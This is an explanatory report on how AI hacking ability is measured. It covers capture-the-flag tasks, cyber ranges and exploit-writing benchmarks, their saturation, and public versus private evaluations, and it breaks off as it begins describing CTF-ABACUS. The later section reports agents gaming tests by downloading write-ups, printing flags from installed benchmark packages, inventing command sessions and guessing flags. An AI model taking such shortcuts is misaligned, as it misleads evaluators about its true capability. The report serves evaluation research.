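# Public benchmarks and private evaluations as measures of AI cyber capability over time

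## How AI hacking ability is tested, and what "public" and "private" mean

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can attack or defend computers. The system is usually a large language model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, which testers connect to tools so that it can run commands. People in the field call a model set up this way an agent. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, and security firms, academic groups and governments also run them.

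The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could carry out multi-stage attacks on small, weakly defended networks, while the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Anyone can obtain and rerun some of these tests. For others, outsiders see only the results the tester chooses to release, if any. Claims about how fast AI hacking ability is growing draw on both kinds, so judging those claims requires knowing what each test measures and how much of it outsiders can check.

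### The kinds of test

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or in how it is set up. An exploit is an input or program that uses the weakness to make a system do something it should not allow.

The simplest tests are knowledge questions, often multiple choice, about topics such as network protocols, cryptography and malware. Attackers and defenders need much the same facts, so a good score is weak evidence of ability in either role. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 87.83% of one set of questions correctly but solved only 19.5% of actual hacking tasks. Those figures are out of date, but the reason for the gap still applies: knowing about a technique is different from carrying it out against a particular system. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) therefore recommends question sets only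 for supporting early testing and catching new versions that have got worse.

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) requires the agent to do the hacking. Testers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. One task might turn on a badly designed cipher, another on a flaw in a website. AISI has a suite of 95 such narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CTFs are mostly evidence about offence, one skill at a time. They also leave out part of an attacker's problem, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out: the agent has explicit instructions to pursue a specific goal, whereas a real attacker works under ambiguity. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic,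 Google DeepMind and Meta.)

Some CTFs also test defence. In the attack-and-defence format, each team runs an identical set of vulnerable services and must patch its own while attacking the other teams'. The version in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) automatically checks every service once a minute, which matters because the easiest way to protect a service is to shut it down. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared AI attackers and AI defenders on 23 such targets. The defenders patched flaws more often than the attackers broke in, but the difference was no longer significant when only patches that kept the service running were counted.

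The weaknesses in a CTF are usually artificial. For a more realistic test, testers can give the agent a real program with a known, catalogued flaw and ask for an input that triggers it. Reproducing known flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers, since maintainers generally want to see a reported bug happen before fixing it. Scores on known flaws depend heavily on what the testers tell the agent. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical known flaws when given the catalogue description of each, and 7% without the descriptions.

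Triggering a flaw may only crash the program. In exploit-writing tests, the agent is given a flaw and must use it to take control. In each of ExploitGym's 898 cases, for instance, the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must produce a working exploit. The best result in Siddik's review is 157 cases. These tests measure almost purely offensive ability, although defenders also use working exploits to decide which flaws to fix first.

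A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must complete a chain of attack steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that they would take a human 20 hours. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the speaker says that ranges differ from CTFs because they resemble the systems of interest, have more complex networks, and measure effects beyond finding hidden information. Ranges have tended to lack defenders, so they mainly show what an attacker could do to an unmonitored network.

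Finally, testers can point an agent at software that people actually use. Nobody has planted a flaw in it, so the testers don't know beforehand whether there is one to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, describes tests of this kind in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days (flaws previously unknown to the people responsible for the software) in widely used programs and mobile devices. Such tests give the most direct evidence of hacking ability. They also bear on defence, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can patch it. But the results are hard for outsiders to check. Irregular left out the technical details because the flaws might still be present in deployed systems.

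All of these tests measure an AI system working without human help. The Frontier Model Forum also lists controlled trials, which compare people using AI with people using only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Those trials help show how much a human attacker gains from AI, for which an autonomous agent's high score is at best indirect evidence.

### One attempt, from start to score

An attempt involves a model, a scaffold, a target, a goal such as a flag, and a grader. A run on the range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has all five.

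The model tested was GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, so the result measures what the model can do. A customer using the released product would not necessarily get the same help.

A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop. Typically, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget. On Zero Energy, the agent worked from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It had network access but no login credentials for the target.

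The target was the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and R&D sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including endpoint protection (software that watches individual machines for attacks) and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration. AISI had not planted a route through the network. It gave the agent only an objective, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the R&D section. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and cost $168.

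A goal like this is easy to grade in principle, because a program can compare the string the agent submits with the correct one. Repeated runs then give a success rate. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The GPT-6 Astra figure excludes a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. Excluding it seems reasonable, but readers need to know it was excluded, because counting it as a failure would lower the rate from 100% to 92%.

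Pass-or-fail grading hides differences among both successes and failures. Both Astra models have a perfect solve rate, but GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solve, well over twice the time and money the other model needed. An agent that completes almost the whole attack but fails to submit the flag gets zero. Counting completed steps captures this partial progress. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in only 3 of 10 attempts, but completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Testers can also use automatic graders to review an agent's progress and summarise where it gets stuck, which helps when there are hundreds of runs to read.

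The set-up matters as much as the grading. On Zero Energy, a mistake in a router's configuration let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed this and said that the models had in effect started from a position of assumed compromise. There were also no security staff to respond, and one set of Windows protections was turned off for technical reasons. The success rate of 12 out of 12 is still a serious result, but it applies to a model without safeguards that started further inside the network than planned and faced only automated defences.

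### What "public" can mean

A public benchmark is a test whose tasks and scoring method anyone can obtain, so outsiders can run it. A private evaluation is a test whose owner withholds the tasks, whether or not they publish the results. A classified evaluation is a private evaluation that a government runs under secrecy law, and its tasks, thresholds and results may all be secret.

These definitions depend on access to the tasks. People who call a test public may also have four other things in mind, and some can be true of a test when others are not.

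- Are the tasks open? If so, an outsider can rerun the test, including on models that did not exist when it came out.
- Are the answers open? An owner can publish a task and keep the solution back. Where solutions are online, a model may have met them in training, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that some CTF successes may come from this.
- Does the tester describe the method? This means the scaffold, the number of attempts, the budget and the grading rule. Developers have no standard way of setting these, so two scores on the same open tasks may not be comparable.
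- Does the tester publish the results, and all of them or a selection? *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that governments, developers and testing organisations may each decide not to share what they find.
- Who ran the test? A developer has a commercial interest in how its own model scores.

ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, has been used both by a developer testing its own model and by independent evaluators. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported a perfect score for its own GPT-6 Astra. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, used the same benchmark to assess Kimi K3, which neither had made, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

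An evaluator with a private suite can likewise be fairly open about its method. AISI withholds the tasks in its narrow suite, but its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the token limit, explains how AISI estimated the tasks' difficulty, and discusses the main sources of error. A developer that runs its own variant of a public benchmark, for example with some tasks removed and an undisclosed scaffold, may disclose less. The classified process that the US president ordered in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the least open of these, with agencies sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

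| Case | Tasks open? | Answers open? | Method described? | Results published? | Who runs it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully open benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Open benchmark, developer's own variant | Yes, apart from any changes | Depends on the benchmark | As far as the developer chooses | As far as the developer chooses | The developer |
| Private suite with published results (AISI's narrow tasks) | No | No | In large part | Yes, mostly as summaries | A government institute |
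| Classified test (the US process) | No | No | May be secret | May be secret; shared "as appropriate" | Government agencies |

Secret test results sometimes reach the news, where reports of them can be less informative than a published summary. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) contains two accounts of one testing exercise. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official told the news agency that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Different kinds of test measure finding a flaw and breaking in. An outsider cannot tell which account is right without a description of the task or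 the success criterion.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that the design, scoring and difficulty of an evaluation must be clear for it to inform decisions about risk, and ideally open to inspection by the wider community. A private evaluation could be clear about all three, but it is harder to open to inspection without revealing its tasks.

### Who uses the results

Developers use these tests to decide on safeguards. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework for managing severe risks, and most of these frameworks call for stronger protections once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. The usual thresholds are the ability to let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and the ability to conduct a whole attack without human help. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest cyber level, "Critical".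 OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests of whether it could be talked out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers need warning before a model reaches a threshold, so they need tests that the current best model cannot already finish. They also need several tests, since the Forum thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to be enough.

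Governments need to compare models from different companies on the same terms, preferably before release. AISI tracks the rate of progress partly to inform how governments prepare. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House has finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that governments should build their own evaluation capacity, because private companies will hold most of the information by default.

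For defenders, the conditions of a test matter more than the score. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, also cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Defenders following such tests over time would want to know which protections have stopped working.

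Forecasters want test conditions to stay the same, because if the tasks, scaffold and budget all change between models, nobody can tell how much of a rise in the score is due to the model. AISI therefore limits its narrow suite to 2.5 million tokens per task, and accepts that this understates what the newest models can do. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to see the strongest performance anyone could get out of the model. One series of results cannot easily serve both purposes. AISI keeps the low limit for its trend but has allowed up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones".

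## How public cyber benchmarks work and how fast they fill up

A public benchmark can give forecasters the stable test they need, but only until it saturates, when the best models score so close to the highest attainable score that the test no longer separates them. Five benchmarks published between August 2024 and May 2026 show how different kinds of tasks are scored and how quickly a benchmark can saturate.

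### Competition puzzles and vulnerable websites

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions held from 2022 to 2024. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). In one task, the agent receives the files behind a login page. One file reveals the administrator's username and password, and another compares values incorrectly, which lets the agent skip the one-time passcode. The agent scores 1 if it uses both weaknesses to get the flag, and 0 otherwise.

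Zhang and colleagues confirmed that all 40 tasks are solvable by writing a solution script for each. They also recorded how long the first human team took to solve each one in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In August 2024 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. Without hints, no model solved a task that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The ranking depended on the scoring rule. When the researchers broke the tasks into intermediate questions and gave partial credit, OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 46.8%, although it solved only 10% of the whole tasks.

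Cybench's tasks are small and self-contained, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can search through a large real program. It also has only 40 tasks, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the standard error for a model that solves half of them is about 8 points. A 10-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is the same size but uses real software. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard catalogue of known flaws. The benchmark contains 40 open-source web applications, each with a flaw rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Setting up each application and reproducing a known attack on it typically took 5 to 24 hours of work. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive.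 In the "one-day" setting, the agent gets the public description of the flaw, and in the "zero-day" setting it must find a successful attack without one.

CVE-Bench's grader checks only the outcome, so an agent can succeed by exploiting any flaw. In one run, an agent was given the description of a flaw in a payroll system but broke in through an easier one in the login form. This is a reasonable way to score whether an agent can compromise a website, but it doesn't establish that the agent could exploit the particular flaw in the catalogue. The benchmark also covers only web applications, and only attacks that end in one of its eight outcomes.

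The paper reports its launch score inconsistently. The abstract gives a best result of 13%. The results section gives 13% for agents without the description and 25% for agents with it, but the introduction attributes the 13% to agents that had the description. All of these are low scores from GPT-4o, and Zhu and colleagues allowed five attempts per task for the best ones.

### CyberGym's two-version rule

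*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes a much larger set of flaws from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with random inputs and keeps those that cause crashes. The set has 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. For each one, the agent receives the program as it stood before the fix and a short description of the flaw (median 24 words). It must then produce an input that triggers the flaw.

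The grader runs that input on two versions of the program, one from just before the developers' patch and one from after it. Both contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory. The input counts as a success only if it crashes the earlier version but not the later one.

In one of the paper's examples, a program that reads image files goes wrong, according to the description, when a certain block in the file is shorter than 5 bytes. The agent found the function that reads the block and built a small image file in which that block was too short. When nothing happened, it added a single zero byte, and the program read past the end of its memory and crashed. The patched program handled the same file without crashing, so the agent passed.

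If the input instead crashes both the unpatched and patched versions, the agent has found a real fault, but probably not the one described, since the patch did not remove it. CyberGym counts this as a failure, even though finding a new flaw can be more useful to the software's maintainers than reproducing the one described. This happened 759 times in Wang and colleagues' tests. Of those inputs, 35 still crashed the latest versions of the programs, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unreported flaws.

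Without the second condition, any crash would pass, but the condition also makes the score depend on the quality of the developers' patches. If a patch only partly fixes the flaw, a correct input crashes both versions and the agent is wrongly marked as failing. The researchers found 18 such patches and, in each case, replaced the later version with the first one that fixed the flaw completely.

CyberGym covers memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. The agent has to trigger a crash but doesn't have to turn it into control of the machine. In the main setting, the agent receives a description that indicates roughly where to look, so this setting doesn't test whether it can discover a flaw. When the researchers withheld the description, an agent running GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in only 3.5% of cases.

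In the current version of the CyberGym paper, Claude Sonnet 4 has the best score on the full set, at 17.9%. GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a random subset of 300 tasks, but it came out after the benchmark's launch in June 2025, so 17.9% is closer to a launch score.

### From a crash to control

Two exploit-writing benchmarks from May 2026 start where CyberGym stops. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, mainly from CyberGym's collection, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To show that its exploit works, the agent must retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent used the assigned flaw.

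The judge makes a large difference to the results. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, which would put the two models nearly level. But only 157 of Mythos Preview's successes and 120 of GPT-5.5's used the assigned flaw, so Mythos Preview led by 31% on that count. The total flag count is still informative, because it includes break-ins through unassigned flaws, which also take hacking skill.

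The main ExploitGym results come from targets with standard defences switched off. When the researchers turned the defences on and reran the successful cases, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The benchmark has no Windows, iOS or Android targets, and an agent that gets most of the way to a working exploit scores zero.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses fewer flaws and records partial progress. All 41 flaws are in V8, and V8's normal defences are left on. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 steps in five groups, from running the flawed lines of code to taking full control. V8 has a sandbox that confines memory errors to one region, so getting memory access inside it and outside it count as separate achievements. The table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each group of steps in at least one of three runs, with the last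 group split into its two steps.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some access to memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program's execution | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

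The ladder shows that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 usually failed to get past the sandbox, while Mythos Preview got past it on about half the flaws. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when OpenAI's Codex software replaced the benchmark's standard scaffold. These models would have looked fairly similar on a test that only measured whether they could cause a crash.

ExploitBench needs no AI judge. For the last step, the grader generates a random string and the agent has to rename the program's main thread to match it, which JavaScript alone cannot do. The agent receives the developers' patch at the start, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can find flaws. Lee and Brumley also leave out turning the exploit into a usable attack and making it work when the target's exact version is uncertain, both of which a real attacker would need to do.

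### How long each benchmark lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gathered results from about fifteen cyber tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym. *CyberEvolver* (2026) cites a CVE-Bench score of 90.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex from an OpenAI system card (the safety report published with a model). Gooding reported OpenAI's perfect ExploitBench score for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

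| Benchmark | Launched | Best score at launch | Later high score | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 17.5% | Near the maximum (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 20 months |
| CVE-Bench | March 2025 | 13%, or 25% with the flaw described | 90.0% on 34 of the 40 tasks (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) | 11 months |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | About 18% | Near the maximum (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 10 months |
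| ExploitBench | May 2026 | Full control on 18 of 41 flaws | Perfect score (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | About 4 months |
| ExploitGym | May 2026 | 157 of 898 flaws | None later than the launch results | Unsaturated at launch |

The times for Cybench and CyberGym are upper limits, since an earlier model may already have come close to the maximum score. The change on CVE-Bench is large even under pessimistic assumptions. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.5% even if it had failed the other six. OpenAI also used the harder setting, in which the model isn't given a description of the flaw.

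Some of the drop in the last column, from 20 months to 4, is real, but the benchmarks also started at different scores. The best model at Cybench's launch scored 17.5%, whereas ExploitBench launched with an unreleased model that already took full control on 44% of the flaws. Among models the public could use, the rise on ExploitBench was larger, from one flaw to all 41 in about four months, assuming that OpenAI's perfect score means full control on every flaw. OpenAI reported that score for its own model, and the number of attempts and the budget may differ from those at launch.

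Published summaries of the best scores can go out of date almost immediately, making benchmarks look further from saturation than they are. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) listed the best results as of early February 2026 as 12.5% on CVE-Bench and 28.9% on CyberGym. Models released that month scored 90.0% on CVE-Bench and 74% on CyberGym, the latter by Claude Opus 4.6.

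### Why the highest possible score can be below 100%

A benchmark can fill up at a score below 100% if some of its tasks can't be solved as written. Cybench's solution scripts and CVE-Bench's reference attacks show that their tasks are possible. CyberGym has an input known to crash the program for each flaw, but the agent has only a description to work out which crash to aim for. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions, or roughly 75 tasks, are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest attainable score.

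ExploitGym's builders know that each of its 898 flaws can be triggered, but they don't have a working exploit for every one, and some may not allow an attacker to run code at all. They told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60–70% were exploitable with defences off. Epoch AI used the midpoint, 65%, or about 584 flaws.

To allow for a ceiling, divide the score by it:

share of the attainable score = raw score ÷ ceiling

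| Result | Raw score | Ceiling | Share of attainable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym | 74% | 95% | 78% |
| An imagined model on CyberGym | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym (120 flaws) | 13.4% | 65% | 21% |
| Mythos Preview on ExploitGym (157 flaws) | 17.5% | 65% | 27% |
| An imagined model on ExploitGym (550 flaws) | 61% | 65% | 94% |

The correction changes how much room for improvement is left, but not which model is ahead or by what ratio. The imagined model with 90% on CyberGym seems to have 10 points left to gain, but can gain only 5. On ExploitGym, a score of 61% would look like the middle of the scale but be almost the highest achievable. A forecaster who did not know about the ceiling would see scores level off there and might conclude that progress in exploit writing had stalled.

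Both ceilings are estimates. If 60% of ExploitGym's flaws are exploitable, Mythos Preview's share of the attainable score is 29%, and if 70% are, it is 25%. In the launch experiments, which included some runs with a longer time limit, models exploited 239 different flaws, or 27% of the set, and these are the only ones firmly known to be exploitable. The exact ceiling hardly matters for now, because Epoch AI found that its overall results were not sensitive to any ExploitGym ceiling from 50% up. It will matter a great deal once models are solving 400 or 500 of the flaws.

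The ceiling for CyberGym is less firm, because an agent given a vague description can still trigger the right flaw by luck. Epoch AI nevertheless suspects that the ceiling is below 95%. The instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must trigger only the described flaw, and Anthropic has reported that the best models produce some kind of crash more than 95% of the time. If Epoch AI is right, many of the remaining failures may come from misunderstanding which crash counts, and the benchmark does little to distinguish two models that both score above 80%.

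### What outsiders can do with open tasks

Epoch AI did not help build CyberGym, but it could find the vague descriptions because they are public. CVE-Bench has had more thorough repairs. *CyberEvolver* reports that a later audit found validity problems in the original evaluation and that version 2.0 fixed them. Version 2.1.0 then changed what counts as success from uploading an arbitrary file to running code on the server.

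Repairs of this kind make it harder to track scores over time, because results from before and after are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's 90.0% in February 2026 was on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, the version that the auditors had criticised. The score may still be roughly right, but a reader who sees only "CVE-Bench: 90%" cannot tell which version it came from.

Outsiders can also rescore old results. Lee and Brumley published the full records of their runs with publicly available models, and Epoch AI used them to calculate the average share of the 16 steps each model completed, a different measure from the paper's. The records for Mythos Preview are not public, so Epoch AI took that model's summary figures from the benchmark's website.

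Benchmark builders also check their rivals' work. Lee and Brumley point out that CyberGym and ExploitGym, unlike their own ExploitBench, do not fix the exact version of every piece of supporting software, so a task might behave differently if someone rebuilds it a year later. They also object to ExploitGym's use of an AI judge. Wang and colleagues had already compared their two judges with human experts on 58 attempts. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attempts that had used an unrelated flaw.

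Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's attempts. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, about five of the model's 157 successes should not have counted, which would still leave Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5. Outsiders can make this estimate only because the researchers disclosed both the error rate and the difference in judging.

Reproducing a score requires both open tasks and access to the model without the safeguards that stop it from hacking. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, it exploited nothing, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. The published results depended on special access from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic took part in running Mythos Preview. The developers of the strongest models can therefore still decide who gets to check a result on a public benchmark.

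### Are public cyber benchmarks "useless"?

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-driven attack testing, says his company had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". He says its agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks.

Armadin benefits from this view because it sells an alternative. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so their results don't show what a newly released model could do by itself. Still, he was right about where the older benchmarks were heading. Within months, single models without such help scored close to the maximum on Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym.

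Armadin's conclusion did not hold for public benchmarks in general. About half a year later, ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared, and both showed large differences between models that had looked alike on older tests. On ExploitGym, the totals ranged from 4 flaws for the weakest model to 157 for the strongest. New public tests also revealed how far apart GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were at writing exploits. Epoch AI says that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two were nearly saturated, which hid the difference.

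Slater also told Axios that current tests cover only the "bare bones fundamentals" and are far from measuring whether a system could do something dangerous in a real environment. New tasks of the same kind would not fix this. None of the five benchmarks here includes a security team that responds, or a network the agent must cross undetected. Although a low score would be reassuring, a high score does not show how much damage the model could do to a defended organisation.

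By September 2026 the evidence in favour of the newer benchmarks had weakened. If OpenAI's perfect score is right, ExploitBench can no longer show whether a model is stronger than GPT-6 Astra. It can still rank weaker models, and the British and American government institutes used it that way for Kimi K3. ExploitGym had far more room in May, when the best model reached about a quarter of the attainable score. But those results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show whether ExploitGym still separates the strongest models.

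## Leaked answers and shortcuts in public tests

A high score on a public benchmark is evidence of hacking skill only if the agent got its flags by hacking. A grader that only checks whether the submitted string matches the flag can't confirm this. An agent can get the right string in at least four ways without carrying out the attack.

### Four ways to get a flag without the attack

A model may remember the answer to a test task because of contamination, which is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in its training data. Old CTF tasks are especially prone to contamination because players publish worked solutions, called write-ups, after a competition ends. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro that could not download the program it was supposed to examine, but called the challenge "well-known"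 and produced the correct flag. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes how a model can invent a whole session of commands and results without interacting with the target, then output a flag it memorised in training.

The agent may also find the answer online during the test, even when the task is newer than the model. When CAISI searched its old Cybench logs, it found that GPT-5 had downloaded a write-up, searched the page for "HTB" (which matches that competition's flag format), and submitted the result.

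Sometimes the test environment exposes the flag. CAISI's agents found one Cybench flag in a configuration file that should not have contained it.

Finally, the agent may guess the answer, for example by combining words from the task description. Every model in CAISI's Cybench logs tried this on at least one task, and none succeeded.

CVE-Bench grades only outcomes, so models can also score without exploiting the intended flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop, but it got the point by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman report that such crashes appeared in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On Cybench, successful look-ups appeared in at least 0.3% of the logs.

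Estimates of how often agents take shortcuts vary a lot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3–3.4% of runs, but argues that agents cheat routinely. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked attempted a forbidden shortcut in some of its cyber tests. However, AISI counted attempts, and says that to its knowledge none has inflated its published results.

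### Old competitions against live ones

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tried to measure the effect of leaked answers by entering agents in live competitions, for which no write-ups existed yet. It compared the results with scores on NYU CTF Bench, a public benchmark of competition tasks from 2017 to 2023.

When several agents enter a live competition, giving each its own account adds extra teams that distort the scoreboard, but sharing one account lets an agent see which tasks the others have already solved. CTFusion puts a program between the agents and the competition's server. The program keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each task, so the organisers see a single team.

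The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Every agent had three attempts per task and about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 14.4% on 180 of the old tasks and 6.3% in five live competitions in July and August 2025. All six combinations of model and scaffold did better on the old tasks. These models are well behind current ones, so the difference between the two rates matters more than the rates themselves.

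In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its score on the old tasks rose from 68 of 540 (12.59%) to 130 (24.07%), a gain of 62. In the logs, the agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 cases and used a write-up in 8. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own software package and printed the flag from it. Look-ups could therefore explain nearly all of the gain, although the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway. The experiment provides little evidence of how often agents would look for answers unprompted, because the instructions required a web search first, and the sample plan for one category of task included an instruction to research "techniques and solutions".

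In these 71 cases, the agent fetched the answers during the test, which is different from contamination. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* confuses the two when it describes the cases as "memorization events". It also says that removing them lowered the success rate by 29%, but that figure comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers told agents without the search tool not to use prior knowledge of the task.

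### How much of the gap is due to harder tasks?

The live tasks may simply have been harder. CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, placings and community votes, and players use this weight as a rough guide to difficulty. The live events had an average weight of 39.64, against 31.64 for the old ones, so difficulty probably explains some of the gap.

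The published results suggest that difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, if event weights are a fair guide to difficulty. Two of the live events, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, had weights of 69 and 55, while the other three were all close to 25, below the average for the old benchmark. The reported percentages imply 176 live tasks and 66 solves across the six agents. All six agents solved at least one task at UIUCTF, and one did at SekaiCTF, so the success rate on the three easier events was at most 9%, still well below 14.4%. The weights may be a poor guide, however, because each one describes a whole event and partly reflects its popularity.

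Telling models not to use prior knowledge gives another estimate of the effect of leaked answers. With D-CIPHER, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together solved 13.6% of the old tasks normally and 9.7% with this instruction. They averaged 5.4% in the live competitions, so the instruction removed just under half of the gap between the old tasks and the live ones. This is weak evidence, because the instruction can't remove memorized answers and may also discourage a model from using legitimate general knowledge. The drop was also only 14 solves out of 360 tries, which could be chance.

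Contamination probably explains some of the difference, but these experiments can't show how much. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive. They also found that the three models ranked in the same order on the old and live tasks, so whatever inflated the old scores did not change the ranking.

### Reading the whole run

In August 2026, Milner and colleagues published CTF-ABACUS, a method for checking individual runs for shortcuts. They applied it to 1,435 runs by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from four public benchmarks: Cybench, CTFTiny, InterCode-CTF and a set from the training site Hack The Box. All six models used the D-CIPHER scaffold.

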